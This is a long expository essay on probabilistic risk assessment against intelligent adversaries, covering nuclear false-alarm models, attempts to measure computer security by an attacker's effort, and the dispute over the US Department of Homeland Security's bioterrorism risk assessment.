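P = 1 − e^(−xt)

The United States held two threat assessment conferences in each of three years between 1977 and 1983 and none in the other four. Six in seven years is a rate of 0.86 a year, so the probability of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.86), or about 58 percent. Barrett and colleagues calculate the rate of wars by multiplying the rate of each kind of alarm by the probabilities of the further steps to war, then adding the results for the different paths.

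The path through unresolved alarms depends heavily on time. Display conferences about possible threats numbered between 43 and 255 a year in the same period, with an average of 143. At that rate, a 30-day crisis would contain 11.7 of them. The model assumes that the time needed to resolve an alarm is exponentially distributed, with a mean of about 3.5 minutes, so the probability that an alarm is still open after w minutes is e^(−w/3.5). Taking the model's most likely decision times for an American president under launch on warning gives:

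| Apparent attack | Minutes to decide | Chance that one alarm stays open | Expected number in 30 days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 20.25 | 0.003 | 0.036 | 3.5% |
| Submarine missiles | 3.25 | 0.395 | 4.6 | 99% |

The president would still have to decide to fire, and there is almost no evidence on how likely that is. Barrett and colleagues, in *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), found one relevant peacetime case. In 1995, Russian leaders held their fire when a Norwegian research rocket looked as if it might be an American submarine missile. One case without a launch gives an average launch probability of one in three under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a developer's record. Barrett and colleagues found no relevant case during a crisis, so the average there is one in two.

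Barrett and colleagues, using American figures for both countries, estimate that the annual probability of an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia averages 0.02, with a median of 0.009. Their 90 percent range runs from 0.0002 to 0.07, a factor of 350. If leaders never believed an alarm outside a crisis, the average would fall to 0.01 and the median to 0.003. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

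The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median estimated risk would fall from 0.009 to 0.003, because leaders would have longer to decide. The effect of better sensors is harder to interpret, because halving the number of false alarms does not halve the estimated risk. The model uses past alarms to estimate how often officers escalate one to a missile attack conference, so fewer past alarms provide weaker evidence that officers will dismiss the next.

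Later work has identified more paths to war, but this shortage of data remains. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) distinguishes 14 scenarios, including several types of false alarm. In a paper for RAND, Barrett wrote that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

### Accidental alarms and chosen ones

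The annual counts are inconsistent with a constant rate. If display conferences followed a Poisson process with a mean of 143 a year, the standard deviation would be about 12, and nearly every annual count would fall between 119 and 167, but only one of the seven does. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive NORAD sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and a change in the Joint Chiefs' criteria for holding a conference. Barrett and colleagues allow for some of this variation by drawing one of the seven annual counts at random in each run of the model.

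The false alarms were also not all independent. A single chip caused three in ten days. If equipment errors occurred independently at two or three a year, the chance of three in a given ten-day period would be about one in 20,000. An analyst can correct for this by counting the three as one fault, but it is harder to account for the possibility that one country's alarm may set off the other's. In 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing for takeoff and raise their own alert, and the Pentagon official who answered could not promise that they would not.

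Political tension does not cause chips to fail, though, so it is reasonable to assume that false alarms from chips and sunlight occur independently of crises. With the model's average inputs, a crisis begins about once in 37 years and lasts three weeks, so the two countries spend about 0.16 percent of the time in one. Only about one accidental alarm in 640 would occur during a crisis. The true share may be somewhat higher, since armed forces move and test more when they are nervous.

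A state that could trigger a false alarm at will would do so during a crisis, when it would also be easier to convince NORAD that an attack was under way. According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so an adversary would need to deceive only the satellites or the radars. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack, in case sabotage or jamming had caused it, so an adversary might need only to disable a radar.

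No official account of the 1979 and 1980 alarms blames an adversary, so a deliberate attack remains hypothetical. Hart and Goldwater attribute the equipment errors to random failures, not to anything outside the system. The nearest documented case is the alarm of March 1980. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that launches from the Kuril Islands were not unusual, but that the possible impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union was training its crews, but the alarm showed that a foreign government can cause a threat assessment conference by firing one of its existing missiles in an unusual direction.

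The 3.5-minute resolution time would also be an unreliable guide to deliberate false alarms. Officers dismissed the June alarms quickly because the sensors detected no missiles, the displayed numbers made no sense and different screens showed different data. A competent attacker would try to remove all three signs of error, which a random fault would do only by chance. This would be difficult because the satellite and radar data would have to match, and NORAD's later safeguards make false messages easier to spot. The difficulty would depend on the attacker's skill and access, which the conference counts don't measure.

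Barrett and colleagues include one deliberate cause, a nuclear terrorist attack that the victim mistakes for an attack by the other country. They take its rate from a survey of security experts and treat it as another Poisson process. Such attacks produce a median of 0.0006 missile attack conferences a year if leaders might believe an alarm at any time, and 0.0000008 if they would believe one only in a crisis. Most of that 750-fold drop comes from assuming that terrorists strike regardless of whether there is a crisis. Most of the reduction would not apply to a group that held back its bomb until a crisis began, though the wait might last decades. They also note that third parties have ways to raise tension between the United States and Russia, so a capable attacker might not have to wait.

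## Measuring computer security by the attacker's effort

NORAD's conference counts don't measure the skill or money an attacker would need to fake a convincing warning. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) was the most serious early attempt to include such factors in reliability mathematics. Its aim was to state the probability that a computer system would withstand a given attack. The best-known security ratings of the time came from the Orange Book, a 1985 US Department of Defense document that graded systems by their safeguards. Like aviation's DO-178C, it set requirements for design and development but attached no probability to the result, so a system with a higher grade could still be easier to break into.

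### From time to failure to effort to breach

Littlewood and colleagues start from the similarity between a system that fails and a system that somebody breaks into. Most of the terms carry over easily:

| Reliability | Security |
|---|---|
| Fault: a flaw that makes the system fail on some inputs | Vulnerability: a flaw that allows a breach |
| Failure: unacceptable output | Breach: behavior that violates the security requirements |
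| Operational profile: how often each input arrives in use | The attackers and their behavior, together with normal use |
| Time to failure | Effort to breach |

The terms "attack" and "breach" cover more than the computer itself. An attack can be bribing an employee or hiding malicious code in the software before anyone installs it. A breach can be something the system's designers never thought to forbid.

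Time is the hardest reliability term to translate to security. A system that nobody attacks can run for decades without a breach, but this is no evidence that it would resist an attack. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replace time with effort, meaning the money, time and skill that an attacker uses. Effort includes work the owner never sees, such as practicing on a similar system elsewhere. It also covers attacks in which time hardly matters, such as offering a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size.

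Let E be the effort that attackers will spend before the next breach. Nobody knows it in advance, so it is a random quantity. The security function R(e) is the probability that the system survives an expenditure of e:

R(e) = P(E > e)

The hazard rate h(e) measures how dangerous the next bit of effort is, given that everything before it has failed. If f(e) is the probability density of E, then

h(e) = f(e) / R(e)

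For a small extra effort d, the chance of a breach is about h(e) × d.

The simplest case is a constant hazard rate λ, which gives R(e) = exp(−λe) and an average effort to breach of 1/λ. The process is then memoryless, meaning that past failures do not change the chance that the next attempt succeeds. The arithmetic of the zero-failure test would still apply. If testers had spent a total effort e on attacks without a breach, the owner could claim with 95 percent confidence that λ was below 3/e.

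A constant rate is plausible for ordinary software failures because the inputs keep coming from the same operational profile. Attackers remember what they have tried, so a constant rate is less plausible for successful attacks.

### Ten thousand passwords

Littlewood and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries passwords at random and never repeats a wrong one. They argue that her failed attempts have value, since she could sell her list of wrong passwords to another attacker. The example also shows how the hazard rate can change.

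Suppose there are n equally likely passwords. The first guess succeeds with probability 1/n. After m failures, n − m passwords remain, so the next guess succeeds with probability

1 / (n − m)

This rises from 1/n to 1. A forgetful attacker who might repeat guesses would have a chance of 1/n every time, which is the memoryless case. With 10,000 passwords, the two compare as follows:

| Failed guesses | Chance that the next guess is right, without repeats | Chance of this many failures, without repeats | Chance of this many failures, with repeats |
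|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 61% |
| 9,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 41% |
| 9,999 | certain | 0.01% | 37% |

An owner who saw 9,999 guesses fail and applied the zero-failure formula would be 95 percent confident that the chance of success per guess was below about 1 in 3,300, even though the next guess was certain to succeed.

People choose some passwords more often than others, and an attacker who knows this will try the popular ones first. Suppose half of all users pick evenly from 100 common words and the other half pick evenly from 9,900 other passwords. The hazard rate, which is the chance that the next guess succeeds given that all earlier ones failed, starts at 1 in 200 and climbs to 1 in 101 on the hundredth guess. If that guess fails, the rate drops to 1 in 9,900, then slowly climbs to certainty. An owner who used the hazard rate measured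 over one part of the attack to predict the next part would therefore be wrong.

The total effort is not enough to predict the outcome either. If ten attackers each independently try 1,000 passwords chosen at random from 10,000 equally likely ones, the chance that at least one attacker succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If they divide the list among themselves, one of them is certain to succeed with the same total number of guesses. Littlewood and colleagues ask whether cooperating attackers could deliberately diversify their methods, as engineers try to do with separately written programs.

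### No fixed operational profile

A password list has a known length, but Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all possible attacks on a real system, even in principle, because an attacker's job is sometimes "to invent that which has not been thought of". An attack that nobody had imagined at the start can become likely once the attacker has studied the system, and one that has failed repeatedly becomes less likely as she gives up on it. They conclude that security will never have the fixed operational profile that reliability calculations rely on.

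The hazard rate falls if an attacker tries her most promising ideas first, because each failure leaves her with worse ones. But she also learns from her failures, which raises the rate. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two effects might roughly cancel out and leave a nearly constant rate, but they had no data. They also suggested that an owner who faces many attackers in succession, each making a small effort, might reasonably assume a constant rate for their attacks as a whole. That could describe the attacks on a company's website, but it is a poor description of one government working on one target for years.

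The owner and the attacker will also disagree about the probability of the same breach, though both estimates can be sensible. The owner may know the password but not the attacker's next guess, while the attacker knows her next guess but not the password. The owner may also fail to notice some breaches, and so underestimate how often they happen.

A further problem is that breaches come in clusters. An attacker who has found a password can log in again with almost no effort. Littlewood and colleagues therefore define E as the effort needed for the first breach through a particular vulnerability and don't count later breaches through it.

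They do not think that these obstacles rule out probability, because they use subjective probability, as in a Bayesian's prior. An owner who is unsure what an attacker will do can express that doubt as a probability, just as an engineer can with doubt about the weather, without supposing that the attacker chooses at random.

Littlewood and colleagues also question whether inventive attackers differ much from nature. Ordinary use also produces inputs that engineers could have anticipated but did not, and in both cases the owner sees something new. They suggest that natural events may be more surprising than attacks, because attackers and owners are all human and share much of their culture. The glint of sunlight that set off the Soviet alarm of 1983 was a surprise of this kind. Engineers who accept reliability figures despite such surprises need a reason to reject security figures because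 of surprises from attackers.

Natural surprises do not depend on which inputs make the software fail. Sunlight does not reflect off clouds more often because software mistakes it for a missile, but an attacker who discovers the mistake will reproduce the glint if she can. A subjective probability can take this into account if the software's owner has some idea how good the attacker is at finding mistakes. Assigning a probability to a breach is therefore justified, but the number will depend heavily on the owner's opinion of the attacker. A long record of normal operation would steadily improve an estimate of natural failures but does little to improve that opinion.

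### Students attack a university's computers

Littlewood and colleagues proposed collecting data by having "tame" attackers attack a real system. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, describe a pilot experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden, which they believed was the first of its kind. The target was 22 Sun workstations in everyday use that shared a file server. The attackers, mostly final-year computer engineering students, had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations but not the server. The rules forbade them to cooperate or seriously disrupt the system.

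Twenty-two people came to the briefing, and 13 submitted at least one report. In seven weeks they sent in 37 reports of attacks and 25 of breaches, nearly half of them in the first few days. About two-thirds of the methods were standard ones that the students seem to have known beforehand.

All nine students who tried to restart a workstation in a mode that gives full control to whoever is at the keyboard succeeded, and seven used this to take over the whole system. Six ran password-guessing software, which could make about 10,000 guesses a second. One 24-hour run on all 22 workstations found seven passwords, including the names of a car model and a place in Mexico. Another student recorded what people typed and collected 28 passwords, including the system administrator's. The administrator hardly noticed the experiment, although he had to restore the system's main password after an attacker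 changed it.

The experimenters had hoped to express each attack's effort as a single number, but found no way to do it. Hours of work were the easiest to count, but they were unsure how to add the computing time on 22 machines, or the value of free software that somebody else had spent months writing. Prior knowledge also made a large difference. Most students who tried the restart method walked up to a workstation and did it, while one spent much longer looking up the procedure in manuals. Some students laid traps that would work only when another user ran a certain command, so their success depended partly on other people's habits.

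The students' reports made the problem worse. Some included planning time, while others counted only time at the keyboard. They also disagreed about what a breach was. Some quit once they controlled the server, disappointed that it had been so easy, so the experiment produced little information about what they would have tried next.

The Chalmers researchers continued with other groups of students. *On the modelling of preventive security based on a PC network intrusion* (Gustafson, Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996) reports an experiment on a network of personal computers. *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996) uses experiments of this kind to develop the hypothesis that an attack has three phases. Breaches are rare and mostly due to luck in the learning phase, considerably more likely in the standard attack phase, and less likely again in the innovative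 phase, when attackers have to come up with new attacks.

Within the standard phase, the times between breaches appeared to be exponentially distributed, as they would be under a constant hazard rate. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) took this as a sign that traditional reliability methods could apply to computer security after all.

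This result is the best experimental support for the analogy, which may well hold for systems that mainly face known methods. But the hazard rate is constant only within one phase and changes between phases. The result also concerns only time, which the pilot had found to be just one part of effort. The owner of a warning system would presumably block the standard methods before installing it. An attacking state would then do most of its work in the innovative phase, where breaches are too rare to show much about their distribution.

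### Ninety papers and 260,000 computers

Researchers proposed many more ways to measure security over the following years. In *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel surveyed 90 papers from 1981 to 2008 and found it unclear whether most of the methods worked. Few researchers had compared their methods with data from real systems, and many had borrowed assumptions from other fields, including reliability theory, without checking that they held for attacks.

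A discussion on the Shostack + Friends Blog (2010) predicted that a repeat of the survey in 2019 would cover many more papers and still reach no firm conclusion. It also suggested that researchers ask which experiment could prove their hypothesis false.

Holm (2014), in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, tested the assumption of a constant rate using every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. If intrusions followed a Poisson process with a constant rate, the times between them would be exponentially distributed. Holm found that a log-normal distribution, which allows for many short gaps and a few very long ones, fitted these times significantly better. A Pareto distribution was the better fit for the time to the first intrusion. Its hazard rate falls over time, so a computer that has gone a year without an intrusion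 is less likely to suffer one in the next week than a computer that has just been connected.

Holm's result does not prove that the rate changes on any single computer, because a group's hazard rate can fall even when each computer's own rate is constant. Suppose that half the computers suffer intrusions at a constant rate of ten a year and the other half at one in ten years. Across the whole group, the rate of first intrusions starts at about five per computer per year. After a year, nearly all the vulnerable computers have had their first intrusion, so the rate among the rest has fallen to about one in ten years.

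Under that explanation, the rate could still be constant in theory, but this would not help the owner of a particular computer, who does not know which half it belongs to. Holm also found that the time to compromise tended to shorten with each successive intrusion on the same system, as Littlewood and colleagues' clusters would produce. The data cover only detected intrusions, and nobody knows how much effort the attackers spent on them.

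Other researchers have tried to calculate the time to compromise from a system's known weaknesses. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) estimates it from the attacker's skill and the system's known and visible vulnerabilities, and compares an industrial control system before and after security improvements. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt (2023) describe several later versions, including their own for industrial control systems and one that estimates the average time for a whole network. These models suit widely used equipment, because researchers publish the vulnerabilities they find in it, but a military's custom-built warning classifier would have no such public list.

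### When the attacker is a state and needs only one success

Littlewood and colleagues advised starting with systems that need only modest security, because only those would suffer enough breaches to study. Missile warning needs far stronger security than the systems they had in mind.

The most convenient assumption is a constant hazard rate. If breaching a system then takes 100 person-years of effort on average, a group that can put in one person-year has about a 1 percent chance of success. A state that assigns 100 specialists to the same system for five years has a chance of 1 − exp(−5), or more than 99 percent.

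Suppose the owner wants to be 95 percent confident that this state's chance of success is at most 1 percent. The hazard rate must be below about 0.01 per 500 person-years, or one breach in 50,000 person-years. By the zero-failure rule, testers would have to put three times that effort, about 150,000 person-years, into attacks without succeeding once. To meet this standard for any attacker, testers need roughly 300 times the attacker's effort. Even to show with the same confidence that the state is more likely to fail than to succeed, they need more than four times its effort.

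Automated attacks would lower costs for both the testers and the state, so the ratio would stay the same. The owner's best chance of improving it is to give the testers the classifier's code and training data, which a foreign state would have to steal. If this access made an hour of the testers' work as productive as 300 hours of the state's, the two budgets would be equally effective. But the owner could not safely rely on that advantage, because a successful theft would remove it.

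A state can also hide its effort by building its own classifier from similar data and searching for mistakes there, so that the first attack the owner sees is the one that works. The owner's record of failed attacks may then include almost none of the attacker's effort. Littlewood and colleagues explain that predicting when a breach will occur requires knowing both R(e) and how much effort attackers will spend over time, which they leave aside as hard to find out. For missile warning, that effort would depend on a foreign government's intentions, and a government that reads the owner's published estimate may change its plans.

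Littlewood and colleagues consider the possibility that R(e) might level off above zero as e grows, which could favor the owner because the system would have some chance of surviving even unlimited effort. That chance resembles the probability of perfection for simple software. A learned classifier almost certainly mislabels some inputs, so its owner would have to hope that nobody can produce any of them with real rockets, decoys or false signals. Testers could check this for a particular kind of decoy, but hardly for every kind a state might invent.

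Effort is more useful for comparing designs than for certifying one. If the same testers need a day to fool one classifier and a year to fool another, a government has good reason to buy the second, even though neither result gives it the probability of a breach. For learned systems, part of the effort is easy to measure in computing time, as researchers did when they attacked a champion-level Go program. Making attacks harder also excludes attackers with fewer resources, such as a terrorist group hoping to fake a missile attack, so a warning system that only a major power could fool would be an improvement. It would do less to stop a nuclear peer from hiding real missiles, because that peer would have the resources to keep searching for a way to fool the system.

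## The US bioterrorism risk assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked the germs and toxins that terrorists might use by the risk they posed. To do so, it expressed its opinions about attackers as thousands of probabilities. It used probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts estimate risk by multiplying the probabilities of events along chains that lead to harm. The method comes from nuclear reactor safety, where the events are mostly things like a valve sticking. In a bioterrorist attack, a person chooses many of the events, and risk analysts spent years arguing over whether the method could account for those choices.

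### Seventeen stages

A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments to guide spending on biodefense. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished the first on January 31, 2006, according to the National Academies' National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The assessment is classified, and its fullest public description is the chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* in the council's 2008 review.

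DHS used an event tree, which starts from a first event and branches into everything that could follow. The tree had 17 stages. A terrorist group decides how often to attack, picks one of eight types of target and one of 28 biological agents, then acquires, produces, transports and releases the agent. At four stages the authorities may stop the attack, and at the last they may detect the release.

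Every branch has a probability, which may depend on earlier branches, and the probability of a complete path is the product of the probabilities along it. If path s has probability P(s) and would kill C(s) people on average, the risk from an agent is

R = Σ P(s) × C(s), for all paths s that use the agent

A typical path had a probability of about one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people, so it added a few millionths of a death to the expected total. The 28 trees had between 1,184 and 192,928 paths each.

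Experts, most of them from the research contractor Battelle, supplied the probabilities. DHS later stressed that the judgments about terrorists came from intelligence analysts. Because the experts were unsure, each probability had a range, and a computer solved every tree 500 times with values drawn from those ranges. The three agents that the experts thought terrorists were most likely to choose had a combined probability of 80 percent.

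The main result was a chart showing the average risk from each of the 28 agents, with a range around each average. DHS also drew up separate rankings for attacks with very many deaths, for research and for developing medical countermeasures.

### The council's objections

DHS asked the National Research Council to review its method. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found problems ranging from mathematical mistakes to the way the assessment represented terrorists. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* concludes that event trees alone are not enough, because they treat an opponent's decisions as random events.

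The review committee gave the example of scientists discovering that an agent is far deadlier than anyone thought. DHS would raise its estimate of the deaths from an attack with that agent, but nothing in the tree would raise the probability that terrorists choose it. Leaving the probability unchanged is right for a valve, which doesn't stick more often when the resulting accident would be worse, but a terrorist who wants to kill as many people as possible would switch to the deadlier agent.

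The committee therefore wanted analysts to calculate the probability of each terrorist decision instead of asking experts for it. Analysts would state what the terrorists want, what they can do and what they can observe of American defenses, and then work out what the terrorists would choose. The committee suggested four methods. One was red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and look for attacks that the defenders have missed. The other three were mathematical, and the simplest would keep DHS's tree but have the terrorist take whichever branch leads to the most expected damage.

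The assessment had other faults. DHS scaled the risks so that the averages for all 28 agents added up to 1, so the chart would look the same even if better detectors and quarantine cut the deaths from every agent to a third. DHS also used a wrong formula for repeated attacks. If each further attack succeeds with probability λ, a group that has succeeded once can expect 1/(1 − λ) successes in all before the authorities stop it. When λ is 0.9, that is ten successes, but DHS's formula gave 1.25. The committee also thought that any attack would change all the probabilities in the tree, so DHS would have to estimate them again before it could assess the next one.

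The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. DHS (2008) objected strongly in a reply to a draft of the review, pointing out that the same committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" a year earlier. It accepted the mistake about repeated attacks but said that the scaling canceled it out and that its White House readers had wanted relative risks. A simpler analysis, which scored the agents on several criteria, had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the ranking. But both analyses came from DHS and may share its mistakes about terrorists, much as separately written programs fail on the same inputs.

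DHS's main defense was that its analysts had discussed the terrorists' aims and decisions before estimating any probabilities, so the estimates already accounted for an intelligent opponent. One committee member had agreed at a meeting in 2007 that an analyst could do this. The committee replied that the analyst would have to think through every stage and alternative in the terrorists' decision, and that it saw no evidence that anyone had done so.

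### What an attack probability describes

DHS asked two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to find out what others in the field thought, and the two reported a real scientific disagreement. In 2010, Ezell and von Winterfeldt published a defense of the method in the journal *Risk Analysis* with three co-authors, including Steve Bennett, the manager of the DHS assessment. Gerald Brown, who had sat on the review committee, and the risk analyst Tony Cox answered it. Both sides were thus defending methods they had helped develop.

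Ezell and his co-authors hold that all probabilities are "conditional on our current state of knowledge" (quoted in Brown and Cox, 2011, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*). They see "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorists and engineered systems. Littlewood and colleagues used the same subjective kind of probability for security. For example, an analyst who does not know that a terrorist group has already chosen anthrax might give it a probability of 0.4.

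Brown and Cox grant that this logic "seems impeccable" for one person making a decision, but they argue that the probability that matters for defense is the one the attacker will act on, which the defender may be unable to work out. Terrorists act on what they know, which may come to include the defender's estimates and the results of research they have yet to do.

### Two targets and a million lives

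Brown and Cox support this with an invented example. An attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B has a 60 percent chance, and both sides know these figures. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or both targets lightly, cutting deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding, so he picks the plan with the better chance.

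On these figures he will choose B. A conventional assessment therefore gives B an attack probability of 1 and recommends spending everything on B.

Now let the attacker research plan B before he commits himself, and let the research tell him for certain whether B would work. There is a 60 percent chance that he learns it would, and he then carries it out. There is a 40 percent chance that he learns it would fail, and he turns to plan A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. Heavy protection of B saves 900,000 lives whenever he attacks B:

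0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 expected lives saved

Light protection of both saves 800,000 lives in any successful attack:

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 expected lives saved

Splitting the budget saves 36,000 more lives on average, although B is still the likelier target. The same method gives the expected deaths for other kinds of research:

| What the attacker can research | Protect A heavily | Protect B heavily | Protect both lightly |
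|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans (he prefers A if both would work) | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox's own figures contradict their claim that the defender's risk is lowest in the third case. The chance of a successful attack is 72 percent in both the second and third cases, and 60 percent when the attacker can research nothing. Brown and Cox reason that an attacker who learns that both plans would fail does not attack. He does attack less often in the third case, but every attack he makes succeeds.

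A state that tries out its decoys on a copy of another country's warning classifier is doing this kind of research.

Ezell's side has a good reply to the example. An analyst who knows that the attacker can research B will give B a probability of 0.6 and A a probability of 0.4, and by ordinary expected-value arithmetic, splitting the budget is then the better choice. If she is unsure whether he can do the research, she can assign a probability q to his being able to. Protecting B alone results in 60,000 + 120,000q expected deaths, and splitting the budget results in 120,000 + 24,000q, so splitting is better if q is above 0.625. The example therefore counts against analysts who forget that the attacker can learn, but it doesn't show that attack probabilities are meaningless. Brown and Cox themselves say that one can model what an attacker may find out.

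The disagreement is about q. A follower of Ezell would ask intelligence analysts to estimate it. Brown and Cox doubt that the estimate would be useful, since the analysts may know nothing about the attacker's research. They cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study, in which, by their account, expert forecasts did slightly worse than random guesses. But Tetlock's experts were predicting political events, so the study is only indirect evidence of how well intelligence analysts can predict terrorist attacks.

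### When the attacker's records differ from the defender's

Past attacks might seem a safer guide than expert opinion. Brown and Cox invent a record of 2,111 attacks of two types to show how it could mislead. The defender sees only the first row, while the attackers also know which of their teams carried out each attack:

| Attackers | Successful attacks of type A | Successful attacks of type B |
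|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite teams | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary teams | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type B works better than type A for both elite and ordinary teams. Its overall success rate is lower only because the attackers have mostly given it to ordinary teams. The defender therefore concludes that type A is four times as dangerous and strengthens the defenses against it. If the new defenses push both kinds of team toward type B, the success rate of each roughly doubles.

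Statisticians also see such reversals in medicine and engineering, so an Ezell supporter could call this an ordinary case of missing data. Attackers differ because they decide which team goes where, and can change the assignment once the defender has acted on the record.

Ezell complained in a letter that toy examples do not show whether the proposed alternatives would work on real terrorism problems. He also called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, reply that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Their logic is correct, but a government cannot learn from a counterexample how often the usual method would mislead it.

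The letter also mentioned a military system for forecasting crises whose standards were 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision. Brown and Cox answer with an evaluation of that system. Because conflicts seldom start or end, a crude model that mostly assumed things would stay as they were could nearly meet both standards, though it would miss the start and end of every conflict.

### Estimates that change the attack

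An attacker who learns the defender's estimates can make them wrong. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. He carries out the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero. If the experts then move his choice to the top of the list, he will pick whatever is now third.

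Estimates can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who doesn't know which attack would work may trust the defender's experts and try the one they consider most likely to succeed. The experts' prediction then comes true whichever attack they ranked first, and Brown and Cox note that a random number generator would have done equally well. A published table of a warning classifier's error rates by missile type could similarly influence which missile a state chooses to fire.

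In both cases, the attacker has to learn the estimates. DHS kept its assessment secret, which makes this harder, but a government can hardly hide its spending on vaccines and detectors, from which an attacker can infer much of what its experts believe.

Secrecy is no help with a third problem, which is patience. DHS's critics were attacking a widely used formula:

Risk = probability of attack × probability that it succeeds × consequences

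The middle term depends on when the attacker decides to strike. Suppose his chance of success each day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and he knows it each morning. If he attacks on the first day it is at least 50 percent, he waits two days on average and has a 75 percent chance of success overall. If he waits for at least 90 percent, he waits ten days on average and has a 95 percent chance. The defenses are identical in both cases, so testing them alone cannot determine the attacker's chance of success.

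### Planning against a choosing opponent

The most cautious of the council's alternatives is a defender-attacker-defender model. The government first chooses its defenses, d, such as a stock of one anthrax vaccine or another. The attacker observes them and chooses the attack, a, that will do the most damage. The government then limits the damage with whatever it has in stock. If L(d, a) is the expected damage that remains, the government picks d to make the worst case as small as possible:

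minimize over d the maximum over a of L(d, a)

Suppose that in the two-target example the attacker sees the defenses, cannot do any research and wants to kill as many people as he can. If the government protects only B, he attacks A and kills 300,000 people on average. If it protects only A, he attacks B and kills 600,000. If it protects both lightly, he attacks B and kills 120,000. Under this model, splitting the budget is therefore the best choice, and nobody has to supply an attack probability.

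The model requires assuming that the attacker sees the defenses, wants whatever the defender most fears, and can work out which attack would be worst. It also requires limits on his money and technology. The National Academies cite a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence of his aims. DHS called the approach worst-case planning and found it unrealistic to assume that an attacker could identify the worst attack, since even the US government, after years of modeling, could not always predict the effects of a biological attack.

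The committee replied in effect that an attacker who has other aims will do less damage than the model predicts. That is true, but a government may still waste money defending against an elaborate attack that no terrorist would think of and neglect a cruder one that somebody will try. DHS's objection is strong when the opponent is a small terrorist group, but weaker for missile warning, because a nuclear state can afford good models of another country's sensors.

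Game theory tries to predict both sides' choices together. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its choice alone, so the prediction, unlike a self-defeating estimate, remains correct when both sides know it. But Rios and Rios Insua point out in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* that the standard version assumes each side knows the other's aims, beliefs and options. Terrorists and governments work hard to conceal all three.

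Rios and Rios Insua drop that assumption in their own method, adversarial risk analysis, which is used to advise only the defender. The defender describes her uncertainty about the attacker's values and beliefs with probability distributions. Many times over, a computer draws a set of values and beliefs from these distributions and finds the attack that an attacker who held them would prefer. Her probability for a given attack is the share of draws in which the attacker prefers it.

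One of their examples concerns undercover marshals on airliners. The defender thinks a hijacking would succeed 10 percent of the time with marshals aboard and 80 percent without. She values the four possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Hijacking succeeds | No successful hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 0 | 80 |
| No marshals | 10 | 100 |

If π is the probability that terrorists attempt a hijacking, the expected value to her is 80 − 8π with marshals and 100 − 72π without them. She should use marshals if π is above about 31 percent. To estimate π, she needs distributions for the value that terrorists place on a hijacking, their estimate of its chances of success, and their guess about whether marshals are aboard. That guess depends on what they think she thinks of them, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua end this sequence at the point where she has no more information,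 use a distribution that expresses ignorance there, and check how much the answer depends on it.

This meets the council's demand that attack probabilities be outputs, and it still follows Ezell's principle, because the result describes the defender's knowledge. It assumes that the attacker chooses what best serves his aims and that the defender's distributions for those aims are roughly right. If the attacker has a research opportunity that the defender never thought of, her π will be wrong.

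Brown and Cox prefer that the defender list every set of probabilities consistent with what she knows, rather than rely on a single set. She then chooses the defense whose highest expected loss across those sets is the smallest. In the two-target example, each row of the table of expected deaths stands for one possibility. The highest number of expected deaths is 612,000 if she protects A, 342,000 if she protects B and 144,000 if she protects both, so she protects both.

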